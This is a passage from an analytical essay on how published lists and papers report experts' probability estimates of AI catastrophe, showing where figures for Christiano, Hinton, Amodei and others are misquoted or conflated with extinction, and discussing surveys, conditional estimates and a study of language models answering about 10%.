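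Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which they say most studies of individual behaviour support. On that basis they conclude that even a small risk of extinction justifies much more spending on AI safety. They also warn that it is unclear whether people's attitudes to their own consumption show how much risk humanity should take. Questioning that link would be a more useful criticism than correcting a row in their table.

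### When a paper turns doom into extinction

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) relies on Wikipedia more directly. It sorts experts by whether they expect one country or company to dominate the world through AI, humanity to lose control of AI, or AI mostly to replace human workers. To support the second view, it reproduces six entries from Wikipedia and describes them as estimates of "human extinction from losing control" of superintelligence. Its footnote, however, quotes Wikipedia's broader definition, "existentially catastrophic outcomes".

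The difference is largest for Christiano, whom the paper lists at 50%. That figure rounds up his 46% for an irreversibly damaged future, which includes many outcomes that most people survive. He gave 20% for most humans dying, and 11% for most humans dying in a world where AI takes over. The paper's 50% is more than four times the 11%, which is the closest of his numbers to what the paper describes. Even the 11% would include a disaster that left three billion survivors.

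Amadori and colleagues also give 50% for Hinton, and this time readers can check the figure through a footnote. The interviewer Jon Erlichman asked whether Hinton was optimistic about finding a way forward that was good for humanity, and Hinton replied, "I'm kind of 50-50 on that," which isn't an estimate of extinction risk. An earlier footnote in the same paper cites a newspaper report that Hinton put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, which is the kind of estimate the list was supposed to contain.

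Amodei's entry is more precise, noting that his 10–25% includes misuse and quoting him at length in a footnote. But misuse isn't loss of control, so the entry contradicts the sentence that introduces it. The paper later names Amodei as a possible representative of the third view, whose supporters generally don't expect extinction, though it acknowledges that many experts hedge between the three positions. His 10–25% is a kind of hedge, since it leaves a good outcome much more likely than a bad one.

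The second view is called the "extinction doctrine", but the term, much like "doom", covers more than extinction. Amadori and colleagues say that it also includes futures in which humanity survives but loses its civilisation or its freedom. They chose the name because extinction is the outcome the view's supporters predict most often, and they consider the others about as bad. That moral judgement is reasonable, but an estimate of the probability of permanent subjugation is still not an estimate of the probability of extinction.

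Scher and colleagues simplify a survey in a similar way. They open their proposal for a halt to superintelligence by saying that many experts see around a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. Two pages later they describe one of the surveys behind this claim more exactly, reporting that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. The opening sentence omits both the condition and the other extremely bad outcomes.

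In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) begins with Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and LeCun at effectively zero, then looks for the beliefs behind such a gap. Field asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. For the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, the average was 1.29 among AI safety researchers and 2.93 among academics. Answers like these show more about a disagreement than two percentages do, although the sample contained only about ten safety researchers.

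Field also found that the least worried experts knew the fewest terms from AI safety research. Growiec and Prettner cite this as evidence that experts disagree partly because some have had less exposure to the arguments. They may be right, but the worry could equally have come first, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, which makes it even harder to tell which came first.

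### Quotations instead of numbers

The page of expert comments accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps much of the detail in the original statements by copying sentences from them. Christiano's entry gives separate figures for mass death and for an irreversibly damaged future, each with its ten-year period. Legg's entry is dated 2011 and includes the question he was answering.

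Some entries include quotations that explain figures Wikipedia gives without context. Leike's 10–90% came from agreeing with an interviewer, who had just offered "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent" as a personal guess. Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too." Emad Mostaque's 50% referred to AI systems more capable than humans "wiping us all out" over an undefined period, and he thought the danger was especially great given the current approach to building them.

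A quotation can also show that a figure answers an unusual question. An interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for the probability of "Victoria Krakovna dying from AI before 2100", and she answered, "off the top of my head", about 20%. A table would probably list her at 20%, next to Bengio, without the question. Her figure could include disasters far short of extinction, because if AI killed half of humanity at random, it would have an even chance of killing her. It would also exclude an extinction in 2095 if she had already died of something else.

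Quotations can still be edited selectively, as the cut in Hinton's answer shows. Everyone the page quotes signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so LeCun is absent. One quotation, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a second-hand account of what the heads of AI companies have said about extinction. Wikipedia's table gives less of each answer but includes people who think the danger is close to zero.

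*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) uses a similar format for a wider set of sources. Its table has one column for who made each assessment and another for the assessment itself, often as a quotation. Anthropic's entry is a passage about the difficulty of training powerful AI to be harmless, with no percentage. The table also reports that the median answer among 738 AI experts was a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. *If Anyone Builds It* reports, from what appears to be the same survey, that 48% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. That figure is compatible with the 5% median but sounds considerably more alarming.

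In a footnote, If Anyone Builds It objects to the whole idea of a single p(doom), on the ground that the risk depends on how society responds. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of catastrophe is 80% whatever governments do. Ben thinks it is 10% if they halt the development of superintelligence and 90% if they don't, and he gives a halt a one-in-eight chance. His overall figure is

(1/8 × 10%) + (7/8 × 90%) = 80%.

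Ann has little reason to campaign for a halt, while Ben has an excellent one. According to the footnote, if everyone who sees "80%" assumes it means what Ann means, they may give up on preventing an avoidable disaster. In Ben's case, the risk would rise to 90% if despair removed the remaining chance of a halt. Giving a separate estimate for each response would avoid the confusion. Christiano partly did this when he said how much higher the risk of takeover would be if nobody tried to prevent it.

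The footnote also criticizes people in Silicon Valley for trading these numbers like baseball cards, and says the numbers may be nowhere near reality. It still says readers should treat them as a sign that experts are reporting an emergency. Shendruk, who also doubts the numbers, tells readers to ignore them. The footnote argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would justify shutting down the field, so its case depends on the experts being right that the risk isn't tiny, but not on their exact figures. Quoting the experts more fully can't establish that they are right about this.

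### Language models that answer 10%

People can now also get a figure from chatbots. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports AI models' answers to a question that 1,321 AI researchers had already answered. The models' answers had a mean of 10.2% and a median of 10%, with the middle 90% ranging from 3.5% to 15.8%. The researchers' answers had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%.

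Models from Chinese developers gave odds about 1.25 times as high as American models did, enough to raise an estimate of 10% to roughly 12%. When the models were asked for the main cause, 88% of their answers were loss of control and almost none were malicious use, which Amodei had explicitly counted in his range.

Such close agreement is more likely to come from shared training text than from more than 200 independent judgments. That text probably includes articles and lists that repeat Hinton's and Musk's 10 to 20%. Developers may also train the models to avoid extreme answers. If the models' answers draw on those lists, a compiler who added a row for "AI models, 10%" would be partly counting existing entries twice.
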